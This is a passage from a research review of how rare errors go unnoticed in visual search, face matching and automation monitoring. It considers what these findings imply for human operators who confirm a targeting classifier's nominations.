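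The 2024 experiments tested whether the effect depends on people being able to quit searching. Volunteers looked for a letter T or L among 24 similar shapes. For one group, the shapes stood still and a new display appeared every six seconds, whatever the volunteer pressed. For the other, the shapes drifted continuously across the screen for 24 minutes, without separate trials or a key for answering "no". A target was present in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

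Across still and moving displays, the 193 volunteers in the analysis detected 48.4% of targets at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower one. The drop was about the same for both, although Becker and colleagues had predicted a smaller drop for moving displays, which had no trial to quit.

A second experiment, with 115 volunteers in the analysis, kept the overall prevalence at 50% but made one target letter four times as common as the other. People detected the common letter 41.4% of the time and the rare one 36.8% of the time. If they had only adjusted their search time to the overall frequency of targets, they should have missed both letters equally often. Operators could likewise miss an uncommon type of error even when errors as a whole are frequent.

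Becker and colleagues propose that people look closely at an item only if its activation exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold rises when targets are rare. In their account, an item's activation comes from a quick, rough impression of the scene and depends on how much the item stands out and how closely it resembles the target. A higher threshold would explain both the quick "no" answers in still displays and the missed targets in moving ones.

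The results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to quitting, but they don't establish the alternative. The average drop was only five percentage points, so a real difference between still and moving displays could have gone undetected in the first experiment. Volunteers took part online without eye tracking, and some may have stopped watching the moving shapes for a while. A stricter criterion for each item would also produce misses in both kinds of display. Becker and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, mainly because of the earlier finding that searchers had never looked at most of the targets they missed.

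### The effect of feedback

The size of the criterion shift, and sometimes its direction, depends on the feedback people get on their answers. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial was associated with a shift towards reluctance 0.97 standard deviations larger than with no feedback. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be small or very large. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

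Experiments with and without feedback may differ in other ways, so studies that vary feedback within the same task provide better evidence of its effect. Several of these studies followed a 2018 result from David Levari and colleagues. Without feedback, people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, while the share of dots from the blue half of the scale fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal-detection terms, people's criterion became more lenient, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

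In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran the dot task with and without feedback. Each volunteer judged 200 dots at 50% prevalence, then 400 at 10%, without being told of the change. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed largely unchanged in both conditions.

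Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can monitor. Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, so they may suspect that they have become too strict and start accepting doubtful dots. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, so they become stricter.

Searches for rare targets show the widening less consistently. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence. Among the 98 who received none, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but false alarms increased when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people who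 received no feedback did not become more reluctant to report rare targets, but did not reliably become more willing to report them either. The blood-cell study found this in both experts and novices.

The effect can also persist when people receive no feedback. The people looking for tools received none, and those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools. But a message on the screen had told them how common tools would be, so they didn't have to work it out from their own answers. The volunteers searching for letters in the 2024 experiments also received no feedback and showed a small effect.

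Operators who review nominations seldom learn whether a particular one was false. If they reject it, there may be no strike and no reason to investigate the object further. If they confirm it, any damage assessment comes later and may repeat the original mistake or, as after the Barisha strike, leave the matter in dispute.

Without feedback, operators can best estimate the machine's error rate from how often they reject its nominations, but this estimate can be far off. The operator in the earlier example caught 50 of 100 false nominations and wrongly rejected about 225 correct ones, so about 275 nominations would seem false to them, nearly three times the real number. Trial-level feedback would correct that impression and could make the operator more reluctant to reject nominations.

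The average shift in the laboratory may therefore overstate what happens to operators who work without feedback, as Caruso and colleagues suggest for applied searches in general. However, operators may carry over a strict criterion from training. Volunteers in the dot experiment who did the feedback condition first stayed strict in the later condition without feedback. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, those who had feedback first showed no widening when feedback stopped. Training that used realistic error frequencies and marked every answer could affect operators in the same way.

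The feedback operators receive may also be one-sided. A commander is likely to notice when a real target drops out, but may never hear of a false nomination that went forward. This could teach operators to reject less often, even if nobody intended it. Lyu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback still needed study. Most of the experiments described here gave either complete feedback or none.

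### Experienced and stated frequency

Telling operators how often the classifier is wrong may not change how many of its errors they miss. Jonathan Lau and Liqiang Huang tested the effect of such information in 2010, in experiments that Ishibashi and colleagues summarise. The background colour of each display indicated a 50% or 10% chance of a target. Sometimes the colour was accurate and sometimes it meant nothing. In both cases, the share of targets people missed depended on the overall prevalence they had experienced. The colour changed only how long they searched before answering "no".

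Ishibashi and colleagues found a similar result when a symbol before each bag accurately showed the odds that it held a target. When targets were rare overall, people gave up searching sooner after a symbol that meant 6% than after one that meant 50%, but the symbols had no reliable effect on misses. People's estimates of the odds were roughly right, so a failure to learn the symbols can't explain why the information had so little influence.

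The last few trials matter little too. In the main experiment, the share of targets in the previous 10 bags had no reliable effect on search time, though a larger set of letter-search data showed a small effect. People seem to build up their sense of prevalence slowly. Wolfe and Van Wert noticed that their volunteers' behaviour lagged behind the changing prevalence, and estimated that people judge prevalence by averaging over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues think it more plausible that each trial's influence fades gradually than that people average over a fixed number of trials.

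If operators' criterion depends on roughly their last four dozen nominations, as estimated, their recent experience would often be the same at very low error prevalences. About 62% of runs of 48 nominations contain no false one at 1% prevalence, and about 95% contain none at 0.1%. The criterion might therefore rise less as prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1% than the cost formula prescribes. No experiment has tested this directly.

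What operators hear about the classifier could still matter more than the experiments with colours and symbols suggest. Ishibashi and colleagues gave their volunteers feedback after every bag, so the volunteers could rely on accurate experience. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Patrick Cox, Dwight Kravitz and Stephen Mitroff in which small differences in the initial instructions greatly affected searches without feedback. An operator who never learns which nominations were false may depend heavily on a briefing that calls the classifier 99% accurate, even though that figure could describe its performance on all objects rather than on the ones it nominates.

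## Does the effect hold when people check a proposed match?

The classifier's box marks where an operator checking a match should look, so the low-prevalence effect should depend less on ending a search early and more on reluctance to report the rare case or the habit of giving the usual answer. Testing this requires tasks in which people judge a proposed identification instead of searching for a target.

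The closest well-studied task is face matching. A volunteer sees two photographs, often a portrait beside an identity card, and decides whether they show the same person (a match) or two different people (a mismatch). A rare mismatch resembles a false nomination because the volunteer has to notice that a pairing which is usually right is wrong this time. Answering "match" to a mismatched pair corresponds to confirming a false nomination.

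### Conflicting results on rare impostors

In 2014, Papesh and Goldinger reported that people often overlook mismatches when mismatches are rare. Their volunteers missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when a tenth were, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Haste does not seem to have been the main cause. Volunteers had no time limit, and the errors persisted when they received warnings after wrong answers, instructions to deliberate, or a chance to reconsider, according to *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020).

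Early quitting is harder to rule out. Weatherford and colleagues note that people answered faster on the mismatches they missed. People still have to compare two side-by-side faces feature by feature, and someone who stops once the hair and jaw match may never check the ears.

An earlier study by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010) found no such loss, even with mismatches in only 2% of pairs. Each volunteer judged 50 pairs, and the last pair was always a mismatch. It was the only mismatch for one group, while the other group had already seen 24 among the first 49 pairs. Weatherford and colleagues object that the final mismatch was much harder than the earlier ones. Its two faces had an average similarity rating of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the other mismatches. The group that saw many mismatches had therefore become used to obvious ones, which could have made it more likely to miss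 a subtle one and so hidden an effect of rarity. Each person also gave only one relevant answer.

Baker and Bindemann (2025) ran a larger test in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, giving 208 people 100 face pairs each. Mismatches made up 50% of the pairs for half of the participants and 20% for the rest. All knew the proportion, and none received feedback. The analysis focused on 40 pairs that everyone saw, 20 matches and 20 mismatches. On these pairs, neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed reliably between the groups.

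The group with fewer mismatches had a much stronger tendency to answer "same". With sensitivity unchanged, this means they accepted a larger share of mismatches and rejected a smaller share of matches. These changes largely cancel in the accuracy figure, which averages matches and mismatches, so that figure doesn't show that the rarer mismatches were less likely to be caught.

People normally judge about 66% of the pairs in this test correctly, which corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 0.8. If someone at that level started from a neutral criterion and then became more reluctant to answer "different" by half a standard deviation, they would detect about 46% of mismatches instead of 66%. They would also accept about 82% of matches instead of 66%, so their average accuracy would fall only to 64%. The size of the shift is an assumption, but the example shows that people can miss many more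 mismatches while their average accuracy barely changes. Baker and Bindemann's result is therefore compatible with the low-prevalence effect. Like most of the visual-search experiments, it shows a change in criterion without a clear change in sensitivity.

### Is feedback necessary?

Papesh and Goldinger told volunteers when they had made a mistake, whereas the two studies that found no loss of accuracy gave no feedback. *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (Papesh, Heisick and Warner, 2018) tested whether this difference mattered. In the first of five experiments, the rarity of mismatches affected people's responses only if they received feedback after each pair. In a second experiment, rarity changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity.

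The remaining three experiments tested whether a short run of frequent mismatches, inserted midway through 200 pairs, would reverse the shift. People who saw few mismatches had become reluctant to report them by the second set of 50 pairs. Only one version of this retraining, which used 18 pairs, made them slightly more willing to report mismatches, and they were strongly reluctant again in the last 50 pairs.

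Weatherford and colleagues varied both feedback and prevalence. In their second experiment, 83 students each judged 100 pairs, of which 90%, 50% or 10% were mismatches. Some students received feedback after every answer, some only after errors, and some never. Prevalence affected accuracy in both groups that received feedback, but not reliably in the group that didn't. A third experiment, with 85 students and more varied photographs, gave the same result for accuracy, but prevalence affected the criterion even among students who received no feedback.

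Each of these experiments split its students among nine combinations of feedback and prevalence, so each combination had only about nine people. An effect on accuracy could easily go undetected in groups that small.

Feedback therefore seems to strengthen the effect, as it does in visual search, but people can also learn in other ways that mismatches are rare. Baker and Bindemann's volunteers shifted their responses after being told the proportion of mismatches. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, the effect also appeared in 841 people of good but not exceptional ability who knew they were in a low-prevalence condition.

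Findings conflict on whether rarity also lowers sensitivity in face matching. Papesh and colleagues found no change, and neither did Baker and Bindemann. But in the second and third experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, students at 10% prevalence were worse at telling matches from mismatches than those at 50%. Those experiments used photographs of each person taken on different days, and the third included selfies at least a year older than the portraits. In the first experiment, where both photographs of a person came from the same day, *d′* did not change with prevalence, though a finer analysis using confidence ratings showed a small difference. Varied appearances may give people more reasons to explain away a discrepancy. Changes in angle and light would give operators similar reasons when they check vehicles proposed by a classifier.

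### Rare mismatches with machine advice

None of the volunteers in these experiments saw a machine's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, added one and varied how often mismatches occurred. Of the face-matching studies, their second experiment comes closest to the situation of an operator checking a proposed match. Volunteers saw each pair of faces with a real face-recognition model's prediction, "match" or "mismatch", and gave their own answer.

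The analysis included 78 people, each of whom judged three blocks of 40 pairs. Mismatches made up 50% of the pairs in one block, 10% in another and 5% in the third, and the order of the blocks varied between people. Nobody received feedback or learned how often mismatches occurred or how accurate the model was. The model made three wrong predictions in each block.

Volunteers had little or no bias at a mismatch frequency of 50%, but they leaned considerably towards answering "match" at both lower frequencies. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect of mismatch frequency on accuracy. People did worse when the prediction was wrong, whatever the frequency. They also did worse on mismatches than on matches.

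The shift in bias is informative, but the absence of a significant change in accuracy is much less so. Each of the two low-frequency blocks contained only one equivalent of a false nomination, a mismatched pair that the model had wrongly called a match. Kokje and colleagues did not rotate the face pairs between blocks, so a difference in difficulty between these pairs could hide or imitate an effect of frequency. More volunteers would not have solved this problem, because they would all have judged the same few faces.

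The estimates for all mismatches, whatever the model predicted, are also very uncertain. In the statistical model, accuracy dropped more from matches to mismatches in the 10% block than in the 50% block, with an odds ratio of 0.26, where a ratio below 1 means a larger drop. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.02, so the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). For the 5% block, the ratio was 1.43, with an interval from 0.25 to 8.17, which includes both a severe loss and a large gain.

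For a typical person and a typical face pair, these estimates imply that people detected about 87% of mismatches in the 50% block, 64% in the 10% block and 87% in the 5% block. Rarity alone is unlikely to make detection fall by 23 points and then recover completely. Differences between the faces are a likelier explanation, because the 10% block had only four mismatches and the 5% block only two.

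The frequency of mismatches also differs from error prevalence. An operator who receives only nominations is like a volunteer who sees only the pairs the machine calls a match. The table gives the number of those pairs in three studies of machine advice, and how many were really mismatches. The text below the table describes the studies by Fysh and Bindemann and by Mueller and colleagues.

| Experiment | "Match" answers from the machine, per volunteer | Wrong "match" answers | Error prevalence |
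|---|---|---|---|
| Kokje and colleagues, 50% mismatches | 21 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Kokje and colleagues, 10% mismatches | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Kokje and colleagues, 5% mismatches | 37 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, third experiment | 144 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Mueller and colleagues, yes-or-no advice | 144 | 0 | 0% |

In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the two low-frequency blocks had almost the same error prevalence, about one in 35, and the 50% block had an error prevalence of just under one in ten. The experiment therefore did not test whether a catch rate measured when half of the nominations are wrong would hold when errors are rare.

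Overall accuracy cannot replace that missing measurement. In the 5% block, 29 people were more accurate than the model, but someone who answered "match" every time would have been too, with 38 pairs correct to the model's 37.

In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that the model was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in a third. The real accuracy was about 93% throughout. Students tended to accept more wrong predictions when the stated accuracy was high, but the difference was not significant. The model was wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs, so this experiment too had little power to detect a change in how often students caught its errors.

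### Does the machine add to the bias?

Mueller and colleagues examined the bias with a system that made no errors on the test faces. Mismatches made up 16 of the 160 pairs. The volunteers knew that about 10% would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. They judged each pair first without help and then with the system's output, which was a similarity score between 0 and 1 for 54 people and only "match" or "mismatch" for 56.

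People given yes-or-no advice and people given similarity scores improved by about the same amount with the system's help, but the yes-or-no group was more inclined to answer "match". This tendency appeared even in the judgements people made before seeing the advice on each pair. In the yes-or-no group, it grew quickly over the first 40 pairs and then levelled off. It grew more slowly in the group with similarity scores, perhaps because scores near the threshold reminded people that some matches were doubtful.

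A further experiment casts doubt on whether the repeated "match" answers created the bias. Another 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing about any face-recognition system, and their bias did not differ reliably from that of the group with yes-or-no advice. The group with similarity scores was significantly less biased than these 111 people. Similarity scores may therefore have reduced a bias that the mix of faces, or the difficulty of comparing them, would have produced anyway.

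Because the system was always right, Mueller and colleagues could not measure how often volunteers caught its mistakes. No volunteer reached 100% accuracy, although they could have done so by following the system every time. People sometimes overruled correct advice, which for a targeting operator would be a false rejection.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) studied wrong advice in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. They put a label beside each of 210 face pairs, only 15 of which were mismatches. The label read "same", "different" or "unresolved", as though a passport gate had already checked the faces. In their first two experiments, each with 30 volunteers, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

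| Instruction | Mismatches detected with a correct label | With an "unresolved" label | With a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully, since some labels are wrong | 70% | 69% | 48% |

In the second experiment, which is more like an operator's task, a wrong "same" label lowered detection of mismatches by about 21 percentage points compared with an "unresolved" label. Mismatches were equally rare in both cases, so rarity can't explain the drop. A false nomination may therefore be harder to catch both because it is rare and because the machine has already suggested the wrong answer.

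Fysh and Bindemann designed their third experiment to make people trust the labels. They removed all wrong labels from the first two blocks of 70 pairs and told volunteers after each answer in the first block whether it was right. Wrong labels appeared only in the third block, where the detection rate for mismatches was 39 percentage points lower when the label was wrong than when it was correct. The difference had been 22 points in the second experiment.

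This suggests that a run of correct advice makes a later error harder to catch, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two figures. Each volunteer saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that last block, so one person's answer changed the group's detection rate by more than three percentage points. When Fysh and Bindemann combined wrongly labelled matches and mismatches, accuracy was significantly lower than in the first experiment, where people were told to ignore the labels, but not significantly lower than in the second, where people were given the same instruction to check.

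The comparison also used only the last block of the third experiment but all three blocks of the others. People get worse at detecting mismatches during long sessions, so tiredness may have contributed. The feedback in the first block is another possible cause. An experiment that varied only the length of the correct run, with many wrongly labelled pairs rotated across volunteers, would separate these explanations.

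### Are professional checkers different?

Most of these volunteers were students or people recruited online, but practice alone does not seem to help professionals who compare faces for a living much either. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave the same 30 pairs, half of them mismatches, to 848 American notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students. Average sensitivity was 1.70 for notaries, 1.77 for bank employees and 1.87 for students, with no reliable difference between the groups. Neither years in the job nor the number of identity checks per week predicted performance.

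Notaries presumably see almost nothing but genuine documents at work. If that experience had made them lastingly reluctant to report mismatches, the reluctance should have appeared in this test. Their criterion was higher than the students' (0.25 compared with 0.01), but the analysis did not support a real difference. A checker's bias may adapt to the test, so a trial with more frequent mismatches than the job might not reproduce the bias that the same person has at work.

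Checking a machine's output can also be difficult when errors are not rare. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* examined people who decide whether any face in a list proposed by a commercial system belongs to a passport applicant. Untrained participants were wrong on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better. This task involves choosing among several candidates, so the error rate does not transfer to checking a single boxed object. But the study does show that people can misjudge a match even when their attention is directed to the right place.

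### When one response becomes a habit

Some misses in visual search happen because people answer too hastily, and an operator who confirms proposed matches quickly could miss errors for the same reason. There is a hint of this in Baker and Bindemann's experiment, where people answered faster on matches than on mismatches when 80% of the pairs were matches.

Psychologists study this kind of error with go/no-go tasks, in which people respond to frequent stimuli and hold back when a rare one appears. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, turned the task into a small-arms simulation. Participants carried guns that emitted infrared light and had to shoot research assistants playing foes but not those playing friends. Seven people took part in the first experiment, which used three proportions of foes, and thirteen in the second, which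 compared a high proportion with a low one.

Participants in the simulation shot friends more often when most of the people they met were foes. Those who fired faster at foes were also more likely to shoot a friend by accident. Both findings are consistent with participants failing to stop a response they had already prepared, although a sample of twenty is too small to estimate the effect's size elsewhere. The simulation is most relevant to operators who confirm each nomination within seconds.

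The effect also appeared in a simulated clerical job. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, had people process 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, as it did in the airport-scanning game. But at 1% each person saw only three attacks, so the lowest point on that curve rests on few observations per participant. The task also involved more than accepting or rejecting a label, and people may have missed attacks because they were concentrating on the clerical work.

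Fingerprint comparison is closer to face matching. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, varied how many pairs of prints came from the same finger. People more often missed matching prints when those were rare, and more often declared a false match when non-matching prints were rare. The second result corresponds to missing a false nomination, and suggests that the bias found with faces is not limited to faces.

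### What carries over to the operator

The shift in bias is the cause most likely to apply to operators who confirm proposed matches. It appears with and without machine advice, in tasks that don't require searching a crowded image, and sometimes without feedback. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues (2026), in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, attribute the frequent gap between people's accuracy on matches and on mismatches to where they place their criterion. On that account, an operator could be good at recognising correct proposals and poor at catching false ones without having two separate abilities. Habitual responding is another plausible cause where confirmation is fast and takes a single action.

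How much the catch rate would fall is far less certain. Papesh and Goldinger found that the share of mismatches missed rose from 25% to nearly 50%, but their volunteers had feedback and no machine advice. Kokje and colleagues provided machine advice without feedback, but had too few wrong predictions to measure the effect. A classifier's errors may also be easier to see than the differences between unfamiliar faces.

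Early quitting probably matters less here than in baggage search. A loss of sensitivity is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the shift in bias, because only some of the face-matching experiments found such a loss. Operators of a very reliable classifier would work at an error prevalence of 1% or below, but no experiment described here measured the catch rate in that range with enough wrong machine answers per person.

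## Do operators catch the rare errors of highly reliable automation?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested much rarer errors than those in the face-matching experiments. In some of their cockpit and control-room simulations, the machine fails only once per session.

A machine can miss an event it should have reported (a machine omission) or report something that isn't there (a machine false alarm). A false nomination is a machine false alarm. An operator who sees only nominations can't catch omissions, so experiments on false alarms are more relevant, but most of the early experiments tested omissions.

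### Three possible causes

An operator can miss a reliable machine's error for at least three reasons.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rarity | The operator has seen few errors and wants more evidence before calling something an error | Fewer errors in recent experience, with or without a machine's advice |
| Complacency | The operator trusts the machine and checks less | Greater trust, and other tasks that compete for attention |
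| Automation bias | The operator has evidence that the machine is wrong but sides with it anyway | The advice itself, even when errors are common |

To isolate the effect of learning that errors are rare, researchers have to vary only how often errors occur. They can detect complacency from records of what people looked at before answering. They can measure the effect of the advice itself by comparing people's judgments of the same kind of case with wrong advice and with no advice.

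Many researchers use "automation bias" more broadly, for any tendency to follow wrong advice, including advice that the person never checked. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

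### From frequent failures to one per session

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation poorly. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They kept a moving cursor on target and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others.

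After about 20 minutes, people working with an automated routine of constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine kept changing in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught missed malfunctions very efficiently at any reliability. The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so it does not show that rarer failures are harder to catch. Critics also objected that even at its most reliable, the routine missed about 12% of malfunctions, far more than real aircraft systems do.

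Molloy and Parasuraman answered this objection in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once. One group performed all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third watched for an occasional signal in a simple visual vigilance task. People with all three tasks were worse at catching the single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. They also caught it more often when it came near the start of the half-hour session than near the end. People who only monitored the engines caught it equally well early and late.

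The failure was equally rare whether people had one flight task or three, so rarity alone cannot explain why only the busier group got worse with time. Complacency fits the result better, because the other tasks gave people something else to attend to. But learned rarity may still have affected the group that only monitored. They could have become more reluctant to report an engine failure and still have caught it if it was obvious to anyone watching.

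People also got worse over the half hour even with only the simple vigilance task to do. An operator who only confirms nominations could resemble either group, depending on how much thought each nomination requires.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the work to repeated sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. One of the two studies tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding.

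As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring declined. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, the dissertation behind these studies, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more monitored it less well. This pattern fits complacency, but poor monitoring could also raise trust, because people who overlook the machine's failures have little reason to distrust it.

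In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested an alarm at four levels of reliability and recorded where people looked. Their 65 engineering students did three simulated flight tasks for 30 minutes. Four of the five groups had an alarm to help them notice abnormal engine readings, which occurred 16 times every 10 minutes. The alarm never sounded falsely, but it missed some of the abnormal readings. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages and the number of events.

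| Abnormal readings the alarm detected | Omissions each person could catch | Omissions caught | Omissions caught by the whole group | Readings that both alarm and person overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 146 of 195 | 7.9% |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 110 of 156 | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 45 of 78 | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 20 of 39 | 3.0% |

The share of omissions that people caught fell steadily as the alarm improved, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With 13 people in each group and only three omissions per person at the highest reliability, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real drop. People working with the best alarm caught the smallest share of its omissions, but it made so few that this group still had the lowest number of abnormal readings missed by both the alarm and the person, as the last column shows.

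The eye-tracking results support the idea that people check less when an alarm is more reliable. People with the two most reliable alarms spent a small and steady share of their time looking at the engine gauges, while people with the least reliable alarm looked at them about as much as people with no alarm. Overconfidence does not seem to have been the cause, because people underestimated the better alarms. On average, they estimated the reliability of the 93.75% alarm at 87% and that of the 87.5% alarm at 80%. They may have decided that their time was better spent on the other two tasks.

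### The Naval Research Laboratory experiments

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, from the US Naval Research Laboratory and several universities, tested both kinds of failure in a task closer to military surveillance. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants in a simulation monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both high and low workload.

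Participants missed machine omissions about 2.5 times as often as machine false alarms, and they caught fewer failures of either kind when the workload was high. A display's reliability made little difference to how well they detected its failures. Their eye movements help explain this, because participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people tend to trust or distrust such a system as a whole.

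Every participant saw all three displays together, so the flat result does not show that rare failures are as easy to catch as common ones. If the displays had about the same number of events, the machine was wrong in roughly one case in six overall, so failures were not rare for anyone. To test rarity, some people would have to work only with the 95% display and others only with the 70% one.

An operator may face the same mixture if several classifiers, or one classifier that recognises several kinds of vehicle, send nominations to the same screen. An operator who judges the system as a whole will not check the weakest classifier's nominations any harder than the others. That could help the operator catch a very reliable classifier's errors, because errors from the other classifiers would keep the operator alert, but it could also lead the operator to miss more of an unreliable classifier's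 errors.

The laboratory's later experiment used an error rate much closer to that of a very reliable machine. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one omission and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the omission, while 67% identified the false alarm.

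The 67% is the closest of these figures to a catch rate for false nominations. In a false nomination, the machine has already marked something, and the person has to decide whether the mark is right. When the machine misses a target, there is no mark to check, so to catch the error someone has to be watching the right feed at the right moment and recognise the target without help, which is ordinary visual search for a very rare target.

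By that measure, a third of people missed the only false alarm from a near-perfect machine. The estimate is rough because each of the 73 people saw just one false alarm, and sampling error alone means the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%. The experiment also had no group that saw frequent false alarms, so it cannot show how many of the misses were due to rarity. Some people might have missed the same false alarm even if it had been one of twenty.

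The error prevalence implied by one failure in 40 minutes also depends on how many targets the machine marked. If it marked 10 correctly, 1 mark in 11 was false, but if it marked 200 correctly, fewer than 1 in 200 were. A confirming operator has to respond to every nomination, whereas these participants watched three feeds and decided when to step in. Having to respond each time could make operators look more carefully, or it could lead them to accept nominations out of habit.

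The change in participants' trust may matter as much as the catch rate. Trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't. Someone who has missed a machine's error remembers only correct results. An operator who confirms a false nomination and never hears of the mistake would likewise gain unwarranted trust in the machine, and might check the next nomination less carefully.

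Participants who caught the false alarm moved their eyes around the feeds in a more complex pattern during the two minutes centred on the failure. This suggests they were checking more actively. But half of that period came after the failure, when some may have been looking around because they had just noticed something wrong.

### What people check before they accept wrong advice

The clearest evidence on the three explanations comes from experiments in which a machine proposes an answer and a person confirms it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for 10 seconds. The computer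 recorded every click, so the experimenters knew which readings each student had opened before accepting the diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 18 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. The other 11 had, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnosis was correct, while those who accepted it did not.

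The second experiment, with 88 new students, was designed to find out what such people had noticed. It used the most automated version of the aid, which repaired the fault by itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. As soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and they answered questions about what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings, which is what complacency predicts.
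- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed.
- One had seen and remembered the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Only the last student clearly showed automation bias in the narrow sense. Manzey and colleagues describe the four in the middle as looking without seeing, and attribute this too to reduced attention. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the reading they had opened was much lower. They may have read the number inattentively, but they were questioned after they had accepted the diagnosis, so they could also have read it correctly and later remembered the value the aid had led them to expect.

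Eleven people are too few to show how common each cause is. In other experiments, wrong advice itself clearly did harm, as the wrong labels did in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching study. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots handling ice on a simulated aircraft. When an aid gave inaccurate information, pilots did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response in addition to showing where the ice was.

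These results show that advice can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone, but not whether people noticed the contrary evidence and overruled it or never took it in. In targeting, a log showing that the operator opened a second image before confirming a nomination would rule out the simplest kind of complacency, but the operator could still have looked at the image without taking in the school beside the vehicle.

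### The first failure and the ones after it

The students' earlier experience with the aid affected how often they followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues divided them into four groups of 22. Two of the groups saw the aid fail at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one used to test the students.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Accepted the wrong one, no earlier failure | Accepted the wrong one, one earlier failure |
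|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

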